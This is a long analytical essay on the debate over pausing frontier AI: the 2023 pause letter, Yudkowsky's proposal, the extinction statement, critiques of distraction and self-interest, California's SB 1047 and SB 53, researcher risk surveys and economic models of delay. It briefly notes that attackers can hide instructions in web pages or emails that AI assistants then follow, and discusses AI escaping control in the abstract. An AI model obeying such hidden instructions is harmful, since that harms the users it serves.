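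Ng's main objection was that a pause would hurt many people by delaying models better than GPT-4, which he thought would improve education and health care. He also expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to take perhaps 50 years, in which case a six-month pause would hardly help anyone prepare. But if six months is trivial compared with that wait, it is also a fairly short delay to the benefits, particularly as people could keep using GPT-4 during the pause.

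Ng considered the 1975 Asilomar conference a bad precedent. He thought biologists had been right to contain viruses because no government can switch off a virus once it has escaped, whereas a government could order an AI company to shut down its servers. This distinction holds for a model that exists only on a company's computers, but not for one that thousands of people have downloaded, such as the model that Kapoor and Narayanan described running on a laptop.

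Ng and the signatories disagreed less than it appeared, since both wanted more safety research, audits and public funding. They differed mainly over how soon AI might become dangerous, and neither side could prove its estimate.

### Would anyone have stopped?

Writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, Bailey (2023, *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause.'*) made a general case against the pause. He argued that people advance by trial and error and would do so with AI too, and he predicted that the pause wouldn't work.

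The early signs supported him on that second point. The day after the letter came out, Meyer (2023), in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, reported little response from OpenAI, Microsoft or Google. Mollman (2023) reported that Google's head, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to a pause when asked about one on a podcast. Even a company that liked the idea had a good reason to refuse, because if it stopped and its competitors didn't, it would lose customers and researchers while the danger stayed about the same. The institute hoped that a public promise by all the companies would remove this pressure, but every company would still have been tempted to break the promise in secret. The signatories asked for a "verifiable" pause, but the letter doesn't explain how anyone could verify it.

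Some people suspected the signatories' motives. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* argued that the threshold would freeze OpenAI, which had the best model, while its rivals improved theirs. The signatories included Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, and Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and left on bad terms in 2018. Musk announced a competing company, xAI, in July 2023. His foundation had given the institute more than 3.5 million euros in 2021, according to PC Gamer, and was its largest listed donor that year. Tegmark called the idea that Musk was trying to slow down a competitor "quite hilarious" and said he had no part in drafting the letter.

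Musk may well have had a selfish reason to sign, but that would be an odd explanation for Bengio's or Russell's signature. The institute also argued that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. It was probably right, since Google and Anthropic took nine months to a year to announce models that they claimed were better than GPT-4. This argument would not apply to a longer pause, and critics also worried that a longer pause would end with a capability overhang.

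### Yudkowsky's case for shutting it down

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, an essay for TIME, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none and that he respected everyone who had signed the letter. He refused to sign because he thought it understated the danger and asked for far too little.

By his reasoning, a six-month pause was far too short. He argued that more than 60 years had passed between the first proposals for AI and the systems of 2023, and that learning to make superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. In most fields people can learn from their failures, but he thought a superhuman AI that got out of control would kill everyone, leaving nobody to try again.

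He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, including those by governments and armed forces. Countries would shut down the big computing clusters, track every advanced chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster, the others should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He was prepared to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

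Parts of Yudkowsky's proposal were more carefully thought out than the institute's. He wanted the cap on computation to fall over time, because better methods let developers build the same model with less computation. A fixed limit, like the one suggested in the FAQ, would gradually stop working.

But the airstrikes, the most extreme part of Yudkowsky's plan, make sense only to someone nearly as sure of disaster as he was. Suppose the moratorium would halve the risk of extinction. If that risk is 98 per cent, the moratorium removes 49 percentage points, which would justify a great deal. If the risk is 2 per cent, it removes one point, and an extra one-point risk of nuclear war might cancel most of the gain. Yudkowsky had an argument that superhuman AI would be dangerous, but nobody in 2023 had evidence that could support near certainty of disaster.

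The institute's FAQ does not address Yudkowsky's argument, although he and the institute agreed that six months was too short to finish the work. In 2025 the institute moved somewhat closer to his position by calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

### Why experts signed

Journalists mostly wrote about the famous signatories. For a course project that spring, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two computer science students at MIT, tried to find out what the less famous experts had been thinking. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly all the early ones from MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions (about 26 per cent). They spoke to 21 people, and the others filled in a questionnaire. The participants came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads.

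Very few of them had signed because they thought the letter might lead to a pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one. Several didn't like the text. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong, but saw that the letter could have an impact because of who else was signing.

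They wanted attention. Some hoped to give companies an excuse to be cautious. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave them "some cover". Others hoped to wake up regulators, or to correct the public's idea of what AI can do. Everyone who took part agreed that AI development was moving too fast.

Struckman and Kupiec report, without giving a count, that a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. A few shared the fear. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that people should not pursue powerful AI if there was even a 1 per cent chance that it would wipe out humanity. More talked about misinformation, scams, people's attachment to chatbots, unemployment and the power of a few companies. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, was angry about the low pay and lack of psychological support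 for people who filter disturbing content.

So some signatories were worried about the same things as Gebru and Mitchell. This weakens the charge that people who supported the pause didn't care about present harms. It also makes the long list of names weaker evidence that experts supported a pause or feared extinction.

This sample can't show what share of all signatories held these views, because the institute had personally approached many of the early ones and about three-quarters of the people contacted did not take part. Nor can it show what experts who refused to sign thought. Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge the bias, and their paper had not been peer-reviewed. The timing may also have influenced the answers. Most of the conversations took place four to six weeks after the letter was published, when critics had already mocked it and no company had stopped, so some signatories may have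 found it easy to believe they had never expected a pause.

### Six months later

The six months ended on 22 September 2023, as MIT Technology Review's *What’s changed since the “pause AI” letter six months ago?* (2023) noted. No leading company had announced a pause. *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023) found that companies and consumers had instead adopted AI faster.

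Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the letter to stop companies from working on more powerful models. He said a "race to the bottom" kept their executives from stopping. The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter"* reports that he still wanted a pause but considered the letter a success, because worrying about AI had become acceptable in the mainstream.

Governments later adopted tracking of the kind the signatories had asked for. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above a certain amount of computation, though President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, also uses computation to decide which models need stricter rules. It is hard to say how much the letter contributed, because the EU had been working on its law since 2021 and ChatGPT would have alarmed politicians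 anyway.

Google said in May 2023 that it was already training its next model, Gemini, so it may well have been doing what the signatories had asked companies not to do. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said in April that his company was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. If that was true, a pause in those months might have set Google back more than OpenAI, which counts against the view that the letter was a plot against OpenAI. In November OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, which it described as more capable than GPT-4. Google announced Gemini Ultra in December and Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, and both companies claimed that their models beat GPT-4 on most of the standard tests they reported.

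These first successors did not cause a catastrophe, and people used them much as they had used GPT-4. With hindsight, the threshold was too low if the purpose was to stop dangerous models. The signatories could answer that they wanted time to prepare and did not predict a disaster from the next model. That is a fair reading of the letter, but it makes the demand for an immediate halt harder to justify, because most of the preparation could have been done while companies kept training.

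The race between AI developers continued, as the signatories had said it would without an agreement. Their claim that developers couldn't reliably control their systems looks stronger after the break-in at Hugging Face than it did in 2023. AI has not automated away all jobs or replaced humanity, but the letter set no date for either, so these worries are as hard to refute now as they were then. Kapoor and Narayanan's warning about hackers has held up well. Attackers can still hide instructions in a web page or an email and get an AI assistant to follow them, and a pause on training new models would not have fixed that.

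## May 2023 to 2024: the extinction statement and the charges of distraction and self-interest

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its extinction statement on 30 May 2023, about two months after the pause letter. Bengio and Russell signed both. Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak more freely about the dangers of AI, signed the statement. So did Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, none of whom had supported the pause, along with some of their employees. More than 350 people had signed by the first day, as Roose reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). Neither LeCun nor any of the leaders of Meta, where he worked, had signed.

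The statement contains no request for research or limits. Altman had complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer pointed out in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023) that the 22-word statement is hardly more nuanced, but that it drops the pause altogether and leaves the companies free to do as they like.

### Why the statement was so short

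Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose that he had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because it would dilute the message. Cheddar's *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts warn* reports that he wanted scientists to be able to sign even if they disagreed about which risks were most likely and what to do about them.

Hendrycks also hoped to encourage people who had kept quiet to speak up. He said many researchers and executives admitted their worries only in private, which left the impression that there were just "a handful of doomers". The Center for AI Safety first showed the text to Hinton and a few other prominent researchers, and it then spread to the AI companies. The centre confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, a sensible precaution after the false names on the pause letter.

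The list is good evidence that many leading researchers took the risk of extinction seriously, but much weaker evidence of how large they thought it was. The centre's press release blurred this distinction with a headline that put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories had agreed only that both dangers deserve priority, and someone could believe that and still think nuclear war far more likely.

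The same day, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) objected even to the claim about priority, arguing that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. If the signatories believed that existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the companies should shut down their data centres at once. If they believed that the danger depended on an unforeseeable scientific advance, governments should deal first with the harm people were already suffering. Lazar and colleagues added that a "rogue human" using AI could do the feared damage well before a rogue AI could.

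This dilemma leaves out the possibility that the danger is years away and takes years to prepare for, which was roughly Russell's position. The point about rogue humans is stronger, because it identifies a danger that could arise without superintelligence. Lazar and colleagues also asked whether there was anywhere "a democratic majority for creating such systems at all". Two years later, the Future of Life Institute made public support one of the conditions in its superintelligence statement.

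### The distraction charge

Many critics thought talk of extinction distracted from the harm AI was already doing. Alex Hanna, a sociologist, and Emily Bender, a linguist and co-author of *Stochastic Parrots*, made this case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing and criminal justice. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* describes a paper by academic ethicists, who also blamed reporters for inviting predictions of disaster.

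Nature's June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* explained how the distraction might work. It argued that governments that believe AI will be all-powerful compete to develop it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. It also argued that doomsday talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

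*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and questions each one. Critics have to show that warnings about extinction cause hype, investment or the prominence of technology executives, and then that these effects draw attention away from present harms. A simpler explanation is that investment grew because ChatGPT impressed people, and worries about extinction grew because so much money was going into AI. More investment also need not reduce attention to present harms, since it gives journalists and regulators more products to examine. The paper accepts, however, that executives who argue for regulating themselves could distract from those harms.

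The philosopher Huw Price objected to *Nature*'s editorial for a different reason. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He compared AI with commercial aviation, which has roughly 100,000 flights a day and about three serious accidents a year, or around one accident per 10 million flights. He treated this rate as a very rough upper bound on the acceptable risk from a technology that threatened the whole species. In a survey of machine learning researchers, the median estimate for an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5 per cent, 500,000 times as high. Price thought that *Nature*'s editors could not possibly have the expertise to dismiss such a risk with the confidence required.

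His argument is a good reply to anyone who wants to stop discussing extinction. It supports the statement's claim less well, because a risk can be large enough to need serious study without being a priority alongside nuclear war. It gives even less support to a measure with serious drawbacks, such as a long pause, whose supporters also have to show that it would work.

### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

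The distraction charge is partly a claim about psychology, so researchers can test it. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody could take part twice, and the samples were balanced for gender and political ideology.

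Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a catastrophic risk, one read five about immediate risks such as bias, one read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The texts came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

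The table shows how reading about catastrophe changed the average ratings. The last column gives the P value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the P values because they were testing many hypotheses at once.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
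|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
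| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines about catastrophe made participants somewhat more worried about it. If the headlines had also distracted them from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only one rating did fall, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale in May, and the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The same rating rose slightly in the larger experiment in June. In every group, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

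They rated the two kinds of harm as about equal in impact, which is odd, because extinction would be worse than any amount of biased software. Perhaps many of them did not take the extinction scenario literally.

The paper's title is a little stronger than its results. Hoes and Gilardi repeat its unqualified claim in their discussion, but when they go through the figures they report only that they found no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction. Hoes was similarly cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems. The experiments measured people's answers shortly after they had read five short texts, so they can't show the effect of years of such coverage.

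A more serious limitation is that participants could rate both kinds of risk ten out of ten, whereas editors, legislators and funders have to divide limited space, time and money between them. The critics' charge was largely about these institutions, and a survey of the public can't test it there. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction. It reports the view of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can obscure documented harms, and treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

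Governments' actions are some evidence against the strongest version of the distraction charge. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement to the European Parliament in September 2023. The EU still passed its AI Act the next year, and most of that law concerns ordinary uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers. So some legislators had heard the charge and agreed with it. Nobody can say whether legislators would have done more about present harms if the statement had not appeared.

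Extinction may also be a poor subject for capturing the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about it have not led to sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to imagine. They found that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, the statement was unlikely to distract most people from present harms, but it was also a weak way to build a movement.

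### Who gains from the warning?

Other critics thought the companies were warning about AI for their own benefit. Dylan Baker, an engineer at Timnit Gebru's institute DAIR, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signatories to someone shouting "hold me back!" before a fight he doesn't intend to have, but when Popular Science asked him for a summary, he said that most of them "mean well."

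This version of the argument, common among AI ethics researchers, holds that fear works as advertising, as it does in Luccioni and LaCroix's "inverted" panic. Bender was still making the argument in May 2026, when she called the companies' warnings "unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

In *AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen (2023), whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, compared the push for AI regulation to the campaign for Prohibition, borrowing the comparison from the economist Bruce Yandle. Many Baptists supported the 1920 US ban on alcohol because they sincerely believed that drink was ruining society, while bootleggers profited because the ban removed their lawful competitors. Andreessen cast safety campaigners as the Baptists and company heads as the bootleggers,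 who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and freely shared models. He thought the bootleggers usually get what they want. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that he also called the fear of AI a "moral panic" and a "social contagion" that should not be allowed to become hysteria.

Andreessen thought companies were frightening people to get regulation, while *Nature* argued that the fear helped them avoid it. Both could be right if a company wants licences for large models, which it can easily afford, but no new rules on copyright or workers' pay. Lazar and colleagues suspected something like this. They wrote that the industry leaders' proposals would "further cement their power", and warned against people who want to profit from bringing fire and also be trusted as the firefighters.

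None of this shows whether AI is dangerous. If Altman would have signed regardless of what he believed, his signature isn't evidence for or against the danger. Readers can ignore the company heads and look at signatories with less to gain, such as Bengio, an academic, or Hinton, who had given up his job at Google. Price recommends disregarding attacks on motives unless they bear on how credible the advice is. The same rule should apply to attacks on Andreessen's motives, since he stood to lose money if governments regulated the companies he invested in.

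### Evidence that would support the charge

The best evidence of insincerity would be internal messages in which executives laughed at the danger they described in public. Altman's writing from before he had an AI product to sell is evidence that he was sincere. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was announced, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

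Insincere warnings should also fade once they are no longer useful. Altman's did become milder. In a September 2024 blog post about the future of AI, he discussed disruption to jobs but did not mention extinction. The critics would predict this, but he could also have become less worried over nine years, or more careful about what he publishes.

Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about human-level AI arriving, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia also played down the danger. Their companies attracted investors easily. One would expect most companies that profit from AI to spread fear if it sold their products, so this record is fairly strong evidence against the idea that the industry as a whole invented the fear, but not against the suspicion that one or two companies exploited it.

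The rules a company supports reveal more than its statements. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that he favoured licences for the most capable models. A month later, Time reported that OpenAI had privately lobbied European officials to keep general-purpose systems like its own out of the AI Act's "high risk" category, which brings extra legal duties. That looks more like the conduct *Nature* described than that of Andreessen's "bootleggers". It also suggests looking at how companies respond when a legislature proposes binding rules, as California's did in 2024.

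### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of the outside groups that sponsored the bill, meaning that they campaigned for it. The bill covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, about five times the outside estimates for GPT-4. It also covered some expensive modifications of such models.

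Developers of these models would have had to write and follow a safety plan, protect the model from theft, and be able to shut it down. They would also have had to undergo an independent audit every year from 2026 and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would have protected employees who reported dangers. Its most important rule would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes that a model committed largely on its own, or something comparably grave.

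SB 1047 would therefore have imposed conditional limits. A company could have trained a model of any size and sold it if it had taken reasonable care.

Opponents nevertheless described the bill as a product of fear. LeCun said it was based on an illusion of existential risk promoted by a few "delusional" think tanks. Andrew Ng argued that legislators should regulate applications rather than the underlying technology. He wrote that an electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and that nobody expects its manufacturer to guarantee it will never do harm. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li feared that developers would stop sharing models openly if they might have to shut them down, although Wiener had already limited the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's firm opposed the bill. OpenAI said the bill would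 slow innovation and that such rules should come from the federal government.

LeCun's description fits only part of the bill. Most of the harms the bill named involved people using AI to make weapons or attack computer systems, a danger Lazar and colleagues had considered more likely than a rogue AI. Ng's comparison is better, but it fails when a developer knows something its customers can't. Unlike a motor manufacturer, the developer of a frontier model often needs months of testing to find out what its product can do, and it is in the best position to do that testing.

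Each side in the dispute also accused the other of self-interest. Hendrycks had co-founded a company that tested AI systems for safety, and critics pointed out that the bill's audits might bring it customers. He gave up his shares in July 2024 and challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to do the same. In August, Wiener accepted several changes that Anthropic had requested, including one that prevented the state from suing a company for careless practices before they had caused harm or an imminent threat. Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill even though it would have applied to his own company, xAI.

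This was bad evidence for Andreessen's theory. The bill burdened rich companies and exempted nearly all start-ups, so it was poorly suited to shutting out small competitors, and most of the supposed bootleggers fought it. Critics who expected companies to warn loudly and then resist binding rules had predicted events better. OpenAI's head had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 15 months later his company opposed the bill, which was aimed at far smaller disasters. OpenAI argued for federal rules instead, but Congress was nowhere near passing any.

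### The veto and what later laws kept

The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He said it could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But earlier that month he had publicly asked which of AI's risks were "demonstrable" and which "hypothetical", much as supporters of the distraction charge were doing.

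The same month, Newsom signed more than a dozen other AI bills, including laws against sexual deepfakes and deceptive election material. So a year of argument about catastrophic risk had not stopped California from legislating on present harms.

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53. He had asked a group of experts, including Li, to study the question, and the bill followed their report. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. Newsom had vetoed the earlier bill for its narrow focus on large models, but SB 53 was just as narrow and differed in how much it demanded of developers.

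Large developers in California now have to publish a safety framework and follow it. All developers above the threshold must report serious incidents, usually within 15 days, and employees who raise safety concerns have legal protection. SB 53 dropped the yearly audit, the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. New York's legislature included a similar ban in its RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated its removal before signing the act that December. Both states mainly require companies to describe their precautions honestly and follow them, and let each company decide how much risk is acceptable.

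## What a delay would cost and what it could achieve

A government deciding whether to delay frontier AI would have to weigh the benefits people would get later, or never, against how much the delay would reduce the chance of disaster. Economists and philosophers have built several models of this choice since 2023. The models depend on an estimate of how likely disaster is, usually taken from surveys of AI researchers.

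### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

A research group in Berkeley has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In the last two rounds it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. One question asks how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". An answer of 10 per cent therefore covers both extinction and futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs.

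*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the results of the 2023 round. The group ran the next round in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026, when the answers were more than 18 months old. The table combines figures from AI Impacts, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), and the Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026).

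| | 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Respondents in the analysis | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Median answer to the question above | 5% | 10% |
| Mean answer | 16.2% | 18.3% |

The median doubled but the mean hardly moved, so the doubling doesn't show that researchers had become twice as worried. In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome this bad. In the next round, 51 per cent did. Because people tend to choose round numbers, the median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent when a small group of respondents changes its mind.

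They also disagree widely. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that a quarter of respondents in the later round gave 1 per cent or less, and a quarter gave 25 per cent or more. He concludes that "the field can't agree on anything".

Nine in ten of the researchers invited did not reply, and those who were worried may have been more likely to answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 results. In an online discussion, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), the safety researcher Paul Christiano calculated that if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond, a reported 40 per cent who see at least a 10 per cent risk would really be about 20 per cent. The same correction would reduce the later round's 51 per cent to about 26 per cent, which would still leave a quarter of the field seeing at least a 10 per cent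 risk.

AI Impacts thinks the bias is much smaller than that. Its 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95 per cent of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5 per cent, as everyone else. This is good evidence that committed campaigners did not produce the result. But it also means that many of these expert estimates came from people who had barely considered the question.

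Other people have given very different estimates. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's mean estimate before the discussion was 50.5 per cent, which shows how much a result can depend on who chooses to attend. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the odds to a coin toss, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

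At the other end, IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* mentions an earlier forecasting tournament in which the specialists' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI this century was near 3 per cent. The tournament's "superforecasters", people with a good record of predicting world events, gave 0.38 per cent. The article is mainly about a panel of 272 experts who judged that 18 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe by 2030. But they counted losses of 100 billion US dollars as a catastrophe, so their figures don't measure the risk of extinction.

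Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support such extinction probabilities and that putting a number on the fear gives it unearned authority. She is right that nobody has calculated them from past events, and AI Impacts itself calls them rough estimates. But a government that lets development continue also relies on a guess about the risk, usually without stating it. The probabilities are most useful for finding out which guesses would change that decision.

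They also reveal little about what researchers want. In the December 2024 survey, 34 per cent of respondents said faster AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 29 per cent chose the current pace and 34 per cent chose slower progress, while 72 per cent wanted more safety research. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may well have shifted over those two years, but the surveys used different questions, so comparing them can't establish by how much.

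### A break-even rule

The proportionality test's comparison of expected benefits and costs becomes simpler for a delay if both are shares of what a catastrophe would destroy. Let c be the cost of one year's delay as such a share, and let d be the amount by which the delay lowers the probability of catastrophe. A delay of T years is worth it if

d > c × T

For a six-month pause, T is 0.5. If each year of delay loses 2 per cent of what is at stake, the pause must lower the probability of catastrophe by more than one percentage point to be worthwhile. The 2 per cent is an illustration, as are the other losses assumed below.

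| Delay | Cost of one year, c | Fall in risk needed, d |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2% | more than 1 point |
| 6 months | 0.2% | more than 0.1 points |
| 10 years | 2% | more than 20 points |
| 10 years | 0.2% | more than 2 points |

If c is 2 per cent a year, a six-month pause is worthwhile only if it removes at least one percentage point of risk. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent would have to believe that the pause removes a tenth of it, and someone who puts it at 1 per cent would have to believe that it removes all of it. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent is too low to justify any pause of that length. A ten-year halt at the same yearly rate would have to remove 20 percentage points of risk, which is more than even the median researcher's total estimate of 10 per cent.

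The answer depends just as much on whether people use the time well. If a pause has only a one in five chance of producing better safety methods, and the public loses the benefits of AI either way, those methods would have to lower the risk by more than five points to justify the pause. The pause could also raise the risk, making d negative, and then it would not be justified however little the public lost.

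A common mistake is to use the survey figure for d. If the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, that is the most a perfect measure could remove, and a six-month pause would remove less. A reader responding to Hanania raised a complication in the other direction, which is that some optimistic forecasters probably assume governments will step in. If so, their low estimates partly reflect an expectation that AI will be restricted, and can't be evidence that restrictions are unnecessary.

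### Growth against survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones examined how much existential risk people should accept in return for faster growth. In his simplest model, AI makes incomes grow by 10 per cent a year but brings a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. Society can use AI for as long as it likes and then stop for good, which ends both the growth and the danger.

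Another year of AI raises consumption by a fraction g and puts life at risk with probability δ. It is worth having as long as

g > δ × v

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones takes v to be about 6 in the United States today. With g at 10 per cent and δ at 1 per cent, people should carry on until v reaches 10. It rises as they get richer, because a third car adds less to life than a first one, while being alive to enjoy what they have is worth more.

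How fast v rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer, and therefore how reluctant they are to gamble with what they already have.

| γ | Years of AI before stopping | Income at that point | Total chance of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

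Economists use all three values of γ, and the evidence does not clearly rule any of them out. So two people who agree about the growth and the danger can make different choices, with one accepting a one in three chance of extinction and the other stopping after a couple of years. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, δ × v is 12 per cent, which is more than the growth AI would bring, and society should not start.

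Jones also finds that if AI helps people live longer, they should accept a much larger risk, even with a high γ, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra income does. Medicine is therefore the best reason to hurry, while cheaper goods are a weak reason for anyone who is already fairly comfortable.

However, the simple model is a poor guide to a temporary pause. In the model, the danger is the same every year regardless of what researchers learn, so waiting achieves nothing. Supporters of the 2023 letter thought a pause would give people time to make AI safer.

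In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones uses the value American regulators place on preventing one death, roughly 10 million dollars. By that standard, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Over 20 years, that is 5,000 dollars a year. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

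He concludes that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk could be justified even if future generations count for nothing, provided the spending has some effect. The result supports a large research programme more directly than it supports a pause. But it shows that a government doesn't have to care about the distant future, or believe disaster is likely, to think that current precautions are far too small.

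Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman of MIT studied a less extreme danger in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology raises productivity but may turn out to be harmful, and if it does, some of the industries that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. People become more confident that the technology is safe as time passes without a disaster, so the best course is to adopt it slowly at first and faster later. If the damage grows with the technology's power, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. Companies adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage.

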